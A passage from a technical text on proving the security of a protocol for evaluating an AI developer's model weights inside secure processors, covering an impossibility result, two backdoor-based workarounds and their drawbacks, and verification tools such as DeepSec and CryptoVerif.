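The proofs based on G_att show that if even one party lacks a secure processor, no protocol can meet the definition for general two-party computation without additional setup. This does not mean that an attacker can steal W. One cause is that anyone can show a signed output to outsiders to prove that somebody took part, which `F_eval` would not allow, though the parties to an evaluation usually want that evidence. The other is that when the developer is dishonest, the simulator has to work out which weights the developer submitted and pass them to `F_eval`. If the simulator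 could work out the weights from the messages, so could a dishonest evaluator who owns the processor.

Pass and colleagues offer two ways around the impossibility, and both are awkward for an evaluation. In the first, each party has its own secure processor, and both enclaves compute the result. The developer's weights would then be inside a machine the evaluator controls. The proof also requires the enclave program to have a deliberate backdoor that lets the enclave's owner make it sign any output. This is harmless between the two parties, because each reads the result from its own enclave. But a developer could make its enclave sign a false score of 98% and show it to a regulator, so `binding` would fail for outside readers.

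The second needs only one processor but adds a global authority that can issue an identity key for each party. The enclave releases a party's secret channel key to anyone who presents that party's identity key. Honest parties never request their channel keys, so this backdoor does no harm in the proof. In practice, whoever holds the authority's master key could create the developer's identity key and read W, so the developer would have to trust one more organisation.

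Tools for this approach are newer than Tamarin and ProVerif. Patrignani and colleagues used DeepSec for the first mechanised proof of this kind, but only for perfect emulation, in which the two systems behave identically. Almost no protocol with real cryptography achieves perfect emulation. Künnemann and colleagues extended the method to realistic, computationally limited attackers and used the prover CryptoVerif to verify parts of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. Proofs of this kind also need a simulator, which has no counterpart in a Tamarin lemma.

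Separate claims are more practical for testing a concrete evaluation protocol, because a failed claim usually comes with a trace that shows the designer what to fix. `F_eval` is still worth writing down first, even if nobody proves anything about it, because the developer and the evaluator can read its few lines, agree on every value the attacker may learn, and add a regulator as a third recipient if the result has to convince one.
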